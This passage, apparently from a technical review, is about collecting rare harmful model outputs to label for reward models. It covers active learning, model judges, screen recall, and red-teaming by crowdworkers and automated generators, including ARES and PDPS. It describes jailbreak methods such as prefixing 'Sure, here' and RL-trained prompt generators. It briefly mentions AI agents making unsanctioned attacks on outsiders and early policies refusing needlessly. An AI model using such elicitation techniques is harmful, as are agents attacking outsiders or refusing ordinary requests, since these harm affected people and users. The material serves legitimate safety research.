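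| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
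| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

The largest enrichment is also the least certain. If the percentages cover all three rounds (about 6,000 texts), random selection found only about two hateful texts with threats, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly. Active selection found about 40, a useful number of examples but still a small share of the labels.

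The classifiers trained on actively selected texts improved more in every category, and the researchers report gains of up to ten times for rare categories. This is good evidence that their mixture of streams beats random selection, but they didn't test the streams separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The likely-harm stream probably did the most to raise the share of harmful texts, but the uncertainty stream could have been just as important for accuracy.

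A screen needs examples of a harm before it can find more. Markov and colleagues struggled to find public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. To get a range of texts, they varied details in the prompts, such as the narrator, the type of text and a word to include. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds, they showed GPT-3 real examples, asked for more, and had the results labelled.

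Synthetic text was a poor substitute for real traffic, however. With public data alone, the classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm on a measure close to average precision. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples, many of them written to correct bias about demographic groups, raised the score only to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic on top of these raised it to 0.621. In a separate test, adding a large quantity of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

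The researchers also changed how they audited labels. If 0.04% of texts involve self-harm, a labeller who never marks any will agree with an auditor 99.96% of the time. So for each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier gave a probability above 50%. They could find false alarms in the first group and harm that labellers had missed in the second. But this audit can't find harmful texts that both the labeller and the classifier missed.

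### Searching for a rare class

When harm is extremely rare, people may do better to search for examples than to label whatever a classifier selects. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) made this case for classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. They put the base rates of such pages between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, depending on the category. Someone with a search engine can find hate speech in minutes, even when it is so rare that labelling random pages might never turn up any.

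They compared labelling with search on several sets of web pages and other texts. As the rare class became rarer, random selection and uncertainty sampling became less likely to select any examples of it. At one in 10,000, neither method reliably selected an example within 10,000 labels. Simulated search, which supplied equal numbers of rare and common texts, produced much better classifiers. In one dataset, where about 1 text in 80 was positive, search remained worthwhile until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In their experience, paid workers could find several hundred rare pages at about twice the cost of labelling.

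Attenberg and Provost's simulation favoured search in one respect, because it drew examples at random from the whole rare class. Real searchers find the examples they think to look for and those the search engine ranks highly. They acknowledge this bias, and found that fixed filters, such as lists of phrases, produced even more biased examples than human searchers did. They recommend using search to find the first examples and, once further searching stops improving the classifier much, having labellers turn to the cases it is uncertain about.

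A developer can search a stored pool of a policy's outputs by similarity. Coleman and colleagues did this with images, representing each one as a list of numbers so that similar images had similar lists. They considered only the nearest neighbours of images they had already labelled, which was about 0.1% of the pool of 10 billion. A single machine could select the next batch in seconds, and the method found about a hundred times as many positives as random sampling. For a language model, the developer could start with one harmful response and retrieve the outputs most like it.

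Similarity search worked better for image categories that form a tight group, such as monster trucks, than for scattered ones, such as meals. Instructions for making one poison may form a tight group, but manipulation probably doesn't, because it can appear in advice about money, health or relationships. *SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this by choosing items that resemble a small set of rare examples but differ from one another. The paper reports accuracy gains of roughly 5 to 18 percentage points on image sets with rare classes, but the method still requires examples of each group.

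### Model judges as the first stage

A language model can follow a written definition of harm, so the developer can begin screening without labelled examples. This largely removes the cold-start problem that Markov and colleagues solved with synthetic text. It also raises the question of whether people need to label the screened outputs at all.

Hakimi and colleagues used Llama to filter comments, leaving 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 then labelled 21.8% of these as hostile to immigrants. The researchers trained small classifiers on about 25,000 of GPT-5.2's labels, which cost $28, and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from crowdworkers, which cost $316. When tested against human labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better for three of the four classifier types.

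Within the filtered pool, none of four active selection methods reliably beat random selection. The researchers suggest that the filter had already provided much of the benefit, since about one comment in five was now hostile. This fits the weak results for active selection on red-teamed harmlessness prompts, where harmful responses may also have been common. A developer with a good filter may gain little from adding a sophisticated active selection method.

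But the model labels had systematic errors. Crowdworkers who labelled a sample of the comments agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. All the model judges flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. A reward model trained on labels like these might learn to penalise the topic instead of the hostility.

The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare as hostile when given a single question, but only 34% when given separate questions about whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. A judge of model outputs could similarly be given one question about whether a response discusses a poison and another about whether it would help someone make the poison.

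Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made between 11% and 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Labellers who only saw cases near 50% would therefore miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

So people should still label a substantial number of screened outputs, especially where the judge and the reward model disagree or where the judge is known to confuse a topic with a harm. People also have to supply the test labels that reveal such confusions. There is also a reason to screen more strictly than in the worked example, because labellers may still overlook harmful outputs when these make up only 1.6% of what they see. Adding a second judge, which raised the share to 22%, would reduce both this risk and the cost.

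### What the screen misses

A screen that catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs in a pool will tend to miss the ones that differ most from the harms it was built to find. If it recognises every kind of harm except one, its overall recall could be 80% while its recall for that kind is zero. Labelling more of the flagged outputs won't correct this, because none of them is an example of the missing kind.

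Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied a similar problem in hate-speech detection. About 1.3% of the social media comments in their dataset were hateful towards a religious group. They first trained a classifier on 50 such comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments, then labelled 1,000 more over ten rounds. The table shows how much hate speech the final classifiers recognised, both about other religions and about Muslims.

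| Selection method | Other religions | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% |
| Random | 17% | 49% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% |

*Discriminative active learning* trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled texts least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 were about religions missing from the starting set. A variant that took half of each batch from comments predicted to be hateful recognised 37% of the hate speech about other religions. This suggests that choosing texts to label by predicted harm makes it harder to find kinds of harm missing from the starting set, although the variant still did better than random selection.

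The problem doesn't arise in every task. Silcock and Löwe had classifiers look for rare news articles about world affairs and sport, starting with only world affairs articles, and every active method still found most of the sport articles. Their best method also didn't solve the hate-speech task, since fewer than one in five of the comments that each classifier flagged were hateful. Still, a developer can't tell in advance which kind of task a new harm will resemble, so it makes sense to reserve some labels for unfamiliar outputs that the screen classifies as safe.

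Real moderation systems miss harm too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 83.7% of posts flagged by the social network Bluesky's moderation system were unsafe, as were 2.7% of random posts. Most networks flag only a tiny share of posts, so even a low rate of unsafe posts overall can mean that many go unflagged. If Bluesky flagged 1 post in 100, for example, its flags would cover at most about a third of the unsafe posts.

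### Keeping a random stream

A developer who labels only flagged outputs can't measure the screen's recall, because every harmful output in the dataset is one the screen caught, so recall appears to be 100%. Attenberg and Provost warn that filters bias the test data as well as the training data. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found that text search helped to train classifiers for rare topics, but that non-random selection made it harder to estimate the classifiers' performance without bias. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on Icelandic blog comments, had people label mainly comments that a model rated at either extreme of a scale. This provides clear negatives as well as likely positives, but little information about the comments in between.

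Checking a sample of what the screen discards can reveal common mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 comments that Llama had discarded, and it found no hostile ones. By the rule of three, however, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments could still be hostile. That would be about 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 discarded, compared with the 5,651 hostile comments that GPT-5.2 found in the filtered pool. The researchers also note that people rather than another model should ideally do this check.

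A developer can overstate a screen's recall by checking everything it kept but only some of what it discarded. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing research, used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce 2,245 publications to 178. Two researchers then read all 178 and about 200 of the 2,067 rejected ones. They found one wrongly rejected publication and reported a recall of 99.1%. But if the sample was typical, the screen wrongly rejected about ten publications in total, and its true recall was about 92%. One mistake is too few for a precise estimate, but the developer should at least weight the sample to represent everything the screen rejected.

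When harms are very rare, a random stream small enough for people to review will seldom include the harmful outputs that the screen misses. In the worked example, the screen rejects about 995,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, or 1 in 50,000. If people read 5,000 of the rejected outputs, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. They would need to read about 150,000 to have a 95% chance. The random stream is more useful for measuring common harms, spotting changes as the policy trains, and keeping ordinary responses in the reward model's data.

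The developer can find more of the missed cases by oversampling rejected outputs that scored just below the cut-off, that a different judge flags, or that look unlike anything people have labelled. Every output should keep some chance of selection, and the developer should record that chance because it is needed to correct for the uneven sampling later.

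## Red-teaming by people and by models

Red-teaming changes the prompts so that harmful responses become more common. Crowdworkers paid by Anthropic to provoke harmful responses from its early chatbots rated about 35% of their attempts as successes, and automated searches have reached similar or higher rates. But both methods find only failures that the searchers or their classifiers can recognise, and they find fewer as the policy improves.

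### Which prompts to look for

A developer who screens outputs takes the prompts as they come and picks from the responses afterwards. A red-teamer replaces the prompts, which raises the base rate before anyone pays for a label. The base rate is

Σ D(x) × q(x),

where D(x) is the share of prompt x among all prompts and q(x) is its elicitation probability. Red-teaming leaves the policy alone, so q stays the same. It moves D towards prompts with a high q.

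Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 30% and the rest never produce harm. About 100 of 100,000 random comparisons would use a risky prompt, and about 42 of those would be mixed pairs. A red-teamer who finds a risky prompt every second try would get about 42 mixed pairs from 200 comparisons.

A developer collecting comparisons should prefer prompts that fail about half the time, because they produce the most mixed pairs, in which one response fails and the other doesn't. Half of all pairs are mixed for a prompt that fails half the time, but only 18% are for one that fails nine times in ten. Red-teamers, by contrast, usually want prompts that fail every time, because those make the most convincing demonstrations.

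Red-teaming also can't measure how often users will encounter a failure. Importance sampling corrects for deliberate oversampling, but it requires the probability of each prompt under both the red-teaming and user distributions. Nobody can calculate how likely a particular crowdworker or user was to type a particular prompt.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. Bai and colleagues used many of the resulting comparisons to train their reward models.

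A worker wrote a short description of the plan and then chatted with a model, usually for up to four turns. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. At the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Showing two responses gave each attempt a second chance to succeed and also produced a labelled pair. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that this doubled the chance of success, which is nearly right when harm is rare. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the two is harmful is 9.75%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises only to 75%.

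Continuing from the worse response resembles multilevel splitting, with the worker scoring the responses. A person can often tell which of two refusals is closer to compliance, even if a judge model would score both as harmless.

Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who made up most of the red team, earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At a success rate of 35%, each successful conversation cost about $4.30 to $5.40 and usually contained several comparisons. A developer would pay more today because current models are much harder to provoke, whereas about 70% of these attempts were against models with no safety measure beyond, at most, a few example conversations.

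The researchers tested four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters).

| Model type | Attempts | How it produced responses | How hard it was to red-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | With one example conversation in its prompt | Easy |
| Prompted | 21,957 | With 14 examples of good behaviour, or training to imitate their effect | About as easy as the plain model |
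| Rejection sampling | 3,981 | Wrote 16 responses and showed the 2 that a reward model rated least harmful | Hardest |
| RLHF | 7,871 | Trained to score well with the same reward model | Harder as size increased, by one of two measures |

Larger RLHF models resisted red-teaming better according to the reward model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. RLHF had trained these models to maximise those scores, so high scores don't prove that people found the models harder to provoke. Rejection sampling was successful, but the researchers thought that the models using it were often harmless because they were evasive.

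The number of successful attempts depends on who judges them. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations. Even after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

The attempts were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers made 80% of them, and some saved time by repeatedly asking for insults, changing only the target group and the first letter. This made sense for workers because the platform paid per task, but a reward model learns little from near-identical attempts.

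### Conversations that only got worse

When workers picked the more harmful of two responses, they also labelled the other as better, so each comparison still shows the correct preference. But the conversation always continued from the more harmful response, so the data include no conversations that continue from the better one.

Suppose a user in a dispute with a neighbour asks how to break into the neighbour's flat. One response gives instructions for forcing the lock, and the other declines, asks what the dispute is about and suggests ways to settle it. The worker picks the instructions. The dataset then contains no example of how the conversation should continue after the thoughtful response if the user gets angry or tries again.

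Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned from the data what not to do but, after the first turn, saw no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. They wanted a model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but some early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on if the only aim is to minimise harm.

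They recommend that other developers have workers choose the best response instead. But in early versions of the experiment, workers who had to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at once sometimes got confused and made labelling errors. One person could instead steer the conversation while another labels the pairs. The developer could also continue some conversations from the better response. Both changes cost more per comparison, but red-teaming produces harmful examples cheaply enough to allow for the extra cost.

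The comparisons also came from a narrow range of policies. Of the roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 used responses from the prompted model and 2,000 used rejection sampling. The researchers later collected 22,000 comparisons from successive RLHF policies, but these all concerned helpfulness. Their reward models were therefore never trained on red-teaming of policies that RLHF had already made safer, although the remaining failures of those policies mattered most.

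### Redwood's injury classifier

A narrower experiment gives clearer figures for how much each kind of search yields. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a model that continues stories and trained a classifier to block every continuation in which a character is injured. The classifier judges one text at a time and is not a preference model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about comparisons. But it shows what happens when people search for a model's rare mistakes, train on them, and search again.

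Each example consisted of three sentences of a story and a fourth that continued it. The table shows how many examples from each source people labelled, and the share they found injurious.

| Source | Examples | Injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Random excerpts, continued by the model (test set) | 100,033 | 2.4% |
| Excerpts selected because injury seemed likely, continued by the model | 166,210 | 10% |
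| Written by people trying to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases of those | 12,514 | 21% |
| Written with the help of a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |
| Written with the tool later, for testing | 1,584 | 84% |

The second row comes closest to red-teaming a policy, because the researchers changed the prompts and let the model write the rest. Changing the prompts alone raised the harmful share about fourfold.

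The figures for the attacks in the lower rows measure something different. Contractors wrote both the excerpt and its continuation, and could submit an example only if it fooled the classifier and they considered it injurious. The 46% therefore means labellers rejected about half of the examples that contractors submitted as successes. Paraphrasing had a lower yield but took much less human effort. By the table's figures, GPT-3 generated another 2,600 injurious examples from roughly 700.

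These examples were valuable because the classifier had missed them. On the random test set, it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Someone labelling random examples would therefore need about 50,000 labels to find one mistake, which would take about 140 hours at ten seconds each. Contractors using the tool found one every 13 minutes. The tool marked the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. The comparison is rough, because two misses are too few for a precise rate and many of the contractors' examples were borderline. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, searching with the tool took far less time than labelling random examples.

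Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time each further successful attack took. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training did not measurably change the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The original classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious continuations, the next missed 3, and the last two missed 2 each. The test could hardly have detected an improvement, because a classifier with half the original error rate would have been expected to miss one example instead of two. The researchers had people label more than 100,000 examples, each at least twice, to find these few errors.

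The minutes needed to find a failure also depend on the attackers. Contractors tended to submit ambiguous cases, especially against the later classifiers. In one researcher's sample of attacks on the final classifier, the worst example only implied that a character's father had already died. Members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies and found more direct injuries. A doubling of the contractors' time therefore doesn't mean that serious failures became twice as hard for a skilled attacker to find.

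The Redwood team soon became less satisfied with the project. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) says it fell short of its original aim, a system that never produced an injurious continuation as far as they could tell. The team thinks success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. This is a warning for developers who need a reward model to be right about nearly every harmful response, because three rounds of search on a much simpler question than "is this harmful?" still left mistakes that a contractor could find within half an hour.

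### Searching with another model

Language models can also write the prompts. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts that drew toxic responses from another. According to Ganguli and colleagues, this work built on an existing set of human attacks and also found private information that the target model repeated from its training data.

The basic procedure repeats three steps: a generator model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier scores the answer for harm. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write prompts whose answers score high. This requires access only to the target's answers, and once trained, the generator can write any number of prompts using little compute for each.

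Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object that this kind of search requires a classifier from the start. They argue that a developer who can already recognise a failure automatically could just filter it out, so searching for more cases adds little. The objection has less force for preference data, because a filter blocks a harmful response without teaching the policy to write a better one, and a developer who wants comparisons needs harmful responses for people to judge. But the objection still explains why a search guided by an old classifier is a poor way to discover new kinds of harm.

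The researchers' solution is to build the classifier from the target model's own behaviour. They first sample many outputs, group them by the target model's internal representations, and draw evenly from each group, so that unusual outputs make up a larger share than they would in a random sample. People then label these outputs, which may change their idea of what counts as a failure. The researchers train a classifier on the labels only after this labelling, and then use it to guide the search.

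They tested the procedure on GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and no safety training, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. Of 80,000 sentences the model wrote without a prompt, under 1% were toxic. With prompts from the trained generators, an average of 31% of its responses were toxic. If every prompt drew a toxic response 31% of the time, 43% of pairs would be mixed. The share would be lower if some prompts drew toxic responses much more often than others.

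A second experiment, on eliciting obviously false statements from a version of GPT-3, shows how misleading a yield can be. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements, 60% as true by common knowledge, 22% as false and 18% as neither. Classifiers trained on these labels rated as false 30% of the original statements and 74% of the responses to the generators' prompts.

The researchers then repeated the search with classifiers trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The responses it produced showed no apparent tendency to be false, although the classifiers rated 95% of them false, a higher share than in the earlier search. Many were toxic or violent passages that made no claim, which the classifiers had not been trained to exclude. Training the classifiers on labels from ChatGPT led to the same result.

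The 74% is suspect for similar reasons. It comes from the same classifiers that the generators were trained to satisfy, and these recognised only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. Several of the printed responses are too garbled to be true or false. Before quoting a search's yield, a developer should have people read a random sample of the results. A few dozen cases are enough to expose a classifier that is wrong about most of what the search found.

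### Why searches repeat themselves

An automated search tends to find one failure and repeat it, because when the reward is only the harm score, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring prompt every time, even if a thousand others score almost as well.

Casper and colleagues added a second term to the reward, based on how far apart the prompts in a batch are in the target model's internal representation. In simplified form, each prompt earns

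harm score + λ × average distance from the other prompts in the batch,

where λ sets the importance of diversity.

Suppose one kind of prompt has a harm score of 0.9 and another has 0.8, and the distance between two prompts is 1 if they are of different kinds and 0 otherwise. With λ at zero, the generator writes only the first kind. With λ at 0.5, it settles where both kinds earn the same total. If s is the share of prompts of the first kind, then 0.9 + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.8 + 0.5s, so s is 60%. With λ below 0.1, the distance term is too small to offset the difference in harm scores, and the generator still writes only the first kind.

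Without the diversity term, the generator in the toxicity experiment wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic response. In the experiment on false statements, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. The term prevented this collapse in both cases, but the prompts were still repetitive. Nearly all of those meant to elicit false statements were about American politics.

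The distance between prompts is also only a proxy for how useful the examples are for training a reward model. Prompts with very different wording can draw the same insult, and similar prompts can draw different kinds of harm. If λ is too high, the generator is rewarded more for odd prompts than for drawing harmful responses. A developer could instead measure the distance between the responses, or limit how many examples people label from each category of harm.

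### Failures that the reward model shares

The searches described so far look for prompts that make the policy misbehave, but not all of these prompts need new comparisons. If the reward model already gives the harmful response a low score, reinforcement learning can correct the policy without more labels. The most important comparisons are those the reward model would get wrong.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for both kinds of failure at once. An attacking model writes each prompt, along with a harmful response and a safe one. A judge model scores the policy's own response for harm from 0 to 5, and the reward model scores the attacker's two responses.

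| Policy's own response | Reward model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores harmful text highly | Add the pair to the reward model's training data |
| Harmful | Gives harmful text a low score | Use the prompt in the policy's training |
| Harmful | Scores harmful text highly | Do both |

The last case is the most dangerous, because further training would make the harmful response more likely. In the first case, the reward model's mistake does little damage as long as the policy doesn't produce such responses, but ARES repairs it before training can lead the policy to produce them. Ordinary red-teaming would miss the mistake, because the policy's own response was harmless.

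The attacker builds each prompt from four parts: a harmful topic, a task, an identity for the supposed user, and a way of framing the request. It begins by choosing these at random. After each success, it raises the weight w of the parts it used to

min(w × (1 + 0.2 × judge score/5 + 0.2 × min(reward score/40, 1)), 0.15).

For example, if the judge gives the policy's response the full 5 points and the reward model gives it a score of 20, the weight rises by 30%, from 0.05 to 0.065. Attacks that fool both models gain the most. The cap of 0.15 keeps any single part from dominating the search. The attacker also raises the weight of related parts, so a success in one area leads it to explore nearby areas. The structure of the search therefore encourages diversity, whereas Casper and colleagues used a term in the reward to do this.

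Liang and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. In nine hours, the search collected 4,000 failures, with a success rate of 63.5%. They fine-tuned the reward model on pairs from the search, mixed with general data, and then trained the policy against the repaired reward model. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share of completely safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. The same procedure with about 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset reached 88%. The share was also 88% when the attacker chose its parts uniformly instead of learning from its successes.

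The repaired reward model was also better at recognising harm. Liang and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on one test of requests that a model should decline, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

They also compared ARES with three earlier search methods, using each to generate 3,000 successful prompts and then repairing only the policy:

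| Method | How it searches | Hours | Safe responses on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Shows the attacker its best earlier prompts as examples | 12 | 81% |
| APRT | Retrains the attacker on its successes over several rounds | 28 | 83% |
| FERRET | Keeps an archive of prompts and varies their type of risk and style | 8.5 | 82% |
| ARES | Combines parts and favours those that have worked | 6.75 | 86% |

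The differences in safety are small, and ARES had to rebuild the other methods, so they may not have performed as well as they could. Repairing the reward model seems to matter more than the choice of search, since the full procedure reached 95%.

After the researchers repaired both models, the success rate fell sharply, to 4.3% of attempts in a second search. The first search took about 6,300 attempts to find 4,000 failures. At the new rate, finding that many would take about 93,000 attempts, and the researchers' limit of 15,000 would yield only about 645 failures. Red-teaming therefore postpones the problem of rare harm without solving it. The remaining failures were also harder to classify. Many were ambiguous between help and harm, and Liang and colleagues expect that further training on such cases would mostly increase needless refusals. These cases may be the most useful for humans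 to label, because a judge model is least reliable on them.

No person labelled the training pairs from the search. The attacking model wrote the safe and harmful responses, and the judge decided which of the policy's responses were harmful. Three security researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 96% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts and all of its "safe" ones. This supports the judge's verdicts on the kinds of harm in the sample, but the check could not detect a blind spot that kept a kind of harm out of the search. Developers who want human preference data could use the same search and have people label the cases that fool the reward model.

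### Finding what one looks for

The main objection to red-teaming is that people find only the failures they think to look for, and there is good evidence for it. Ganguli and colleagues had trained their models partly on computer code, yet none of the attacks in their data asked for malicious code. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would behave badly when asked to play a malicious character, but the crowdworkers' data didn't contain these attacks either. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

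Automated searches have a similar weakness. ARES can only combine topics from a list that someone wrote, and it covers only single exchanges of text. It would not have found the unsanctioned attacks that AISI's agents made on outsiders, which took many steps and required internet access.

A common reply is that failures overlap, so a developer doesn't have to find each one separately. Ziegler and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Training on examples that contractors wrote by hand also made the classifier harder to fool with the tool, even though the tool produced a different style of attack. But attacks designed to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the weaknesses had been there from the beginning and earlier rounds of search had missed them.

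A developer can also give searchers a list of harms to cover while leaving them free to go beyond it. Ganguli and colleagues chose an open-ended approach and later thought that combining it with a list might be better. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 categories, many fell under "other", which suggests that a fixed list would have missed some. But a list would help to cover harms that searchers neglect. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects, perhaps partly because the researchers had encouraged workers to avoid topics that upset them. That was the right way to treat the workers, but it means that a developer who needs examples of the worst harms can't rely on volunteers to supply them.

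Automated search can sometimes go beyond what its designers had in mind. In the experiment on false statements, the generators focused on politics, although almost none of the statements that contractors had labelled false were political. Casper and colleagues interpret this as the classifiers generalising to a new subject. The classifiers could equally have been easy to fool about politics, and nobody reports checking the responses by hand, so the result is only weak evidence that automated search can go beyond its designers' expectations.

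Using several kinds of searcher is more reliable. Redwood's researchers and contractors found different failures with the same tool, and subject experts would presumably find others. Having separate teams also makes it possible to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unfound, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure and another, working independently, finds 15, including 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If the second team also found 60% of all kinds, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total, of which the two teams have found 23. The true total is probably higher, because a failure that one team finds hard to imagine is likely to be hard for the other too.

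## Harmful responses that ordinary sampling does not supply

Red-teamers change the prompt to make harm more likely. A developer can instead keep the prompt and change where the responses come from. Drawing many different responses from the policy is the safest choice, because the harmful ones are failures that the policy can produce. Responses from a less safe model or a simulator can include harms that the policy almost never produces, but a reward model trained on them may learn to penalise their style instead of their harm.

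### Many different answers to one prompt

Most responses to a plainly harmful request are the same refusal in slightly different words, so ordinary sampling spends most of its computation on repeats. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, describe a method that drops the repeats early, which they call Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS). To get 16 responses to one request, it takes five steps:

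1. The policy starts 1,024 responses and writes the first 64 tokens of each.
2. A selection algorithm keeps 256 of these openings.
3. The policy adds 64 tokens to each, and the algorithm keeps 64.
4. The policy adds 128 tokens to each, and the algorithm keeps 16.
5. The policy finishes those 16 with up to 256 more tokens each.

At each selection step, the algorithm looks for the set with the highest value of

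average quality + λ × average distance between two responses in the set.

Quality is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to a response's tokens, so gibberish scores low. Distance is measured between the policy's internal representations of the responses. Suppose 1,020 of the 1,024 openings are refusals and 4 begin to comply. A random choice of 16 would include at least one of the 4 only about 6% of the time. A choice that favours distance is much more likely to include one, because the refusals are close together. The selection doesn't use a judge of harm, so it isn't limited to the harms a judge can recognise.

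The researchers tested PDPS on four openly available chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with Diverse Beam Search, an older method that discourages candidates from using the same words. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

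| Finished responses per request | Ordinary sampling | Diverse Beam Search | PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 43% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 61% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 97% | | |

To finish 64 responses of 512 tokens, PDPS generates about 106,000 tokens, enough for 208 ordinary responses of that length. It still took only 8% to 29% of the time needed to generate 1,024 full responses. If people read every finished response, the methods should be compared at equal numbers of finished responses, where PDPS has a large advantage. If a model judge screens the responses first, a developer could generate 1,024 ordinary ones and get about the same result using more computation.

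Some of the measured successes may be errors. For one model and benchmark, 64 PDPS responses succeeded on 81% of requests, while 1,024 full responses succeeded on 73%. Discarding some openings shouldn't produce a higher success rate than finishing them all, so chance or mistakes in judging probably explain the difference. With so many responses per request, false alarms could inflate all these rates, as they could in Angell and colleagues' tests.

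The harmful responses from PDPS were also more useful for training. Hajra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with harmful responses as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. Before training, 64 ordinary samples per request included at least one harmful response for 75% of requests. This fell to 36% after training on harmful responses from ordinary sampling, and to 24% after training on those from PDPS. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the greater variety of the PDPS responses. But PDPS also found harmful responses to more requests, so quantity could explain part of the difference. The experiment measured the policy's behaviour and did not test whether the responses make a reward model more accurate.

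Diverse sampling works less well when harmful responses are extremely rare. For Qwen3-32B on one benchmark, 1,024 full responses per request included a harmful one for only 56% of requests, and 64 PDPS responses did so for 43%. When the researchers added "Sure, here" to each request, PDPS found harmful responses for 100% of requests and ordinary sampling for 99%. This small change to the prompt made harmful responses so common that selecting for diversity hardly mattered.

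The method also assumes that harmful responses look different from harmless ones. Bomb-making instructions differ from a refusal within a few words, but a page of medical advice with one wrong dose may look like the correct version until the wrong number appears, so the algorithm could discard it as a repeat. PDPS is therefore better suited to requests the policy should refuse than to subtle errors in otherwise acceptable answers.

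### Responses from less safe models

If the policy rarely responds harmfully to a prompt, a developer can get the harmful response from a model that often does, such as an older, weaker or less safety-trained one. A person or a model can also write one deliberately, although Markov and colleagues found synthetic text a poor substitute for real traffic in their work on moderation.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a large public dataset with responses from models that had little safety training. They fine-tuned base versions of Meta's openly available Llama models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They avoided ready-made chat models, mainly to make the training history more transparent and keep the models small enough for academic researchers.

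The dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference judgements. Language models wrote most of the prompts, including 14% from a model without safety restrictions. The researchers generated prompts separately for each of 19 categories of harm and asked for three levels of severity. This helps with harms that need their own examples, because a developer doesn't have to wait for them to appear in ordinary traffic.

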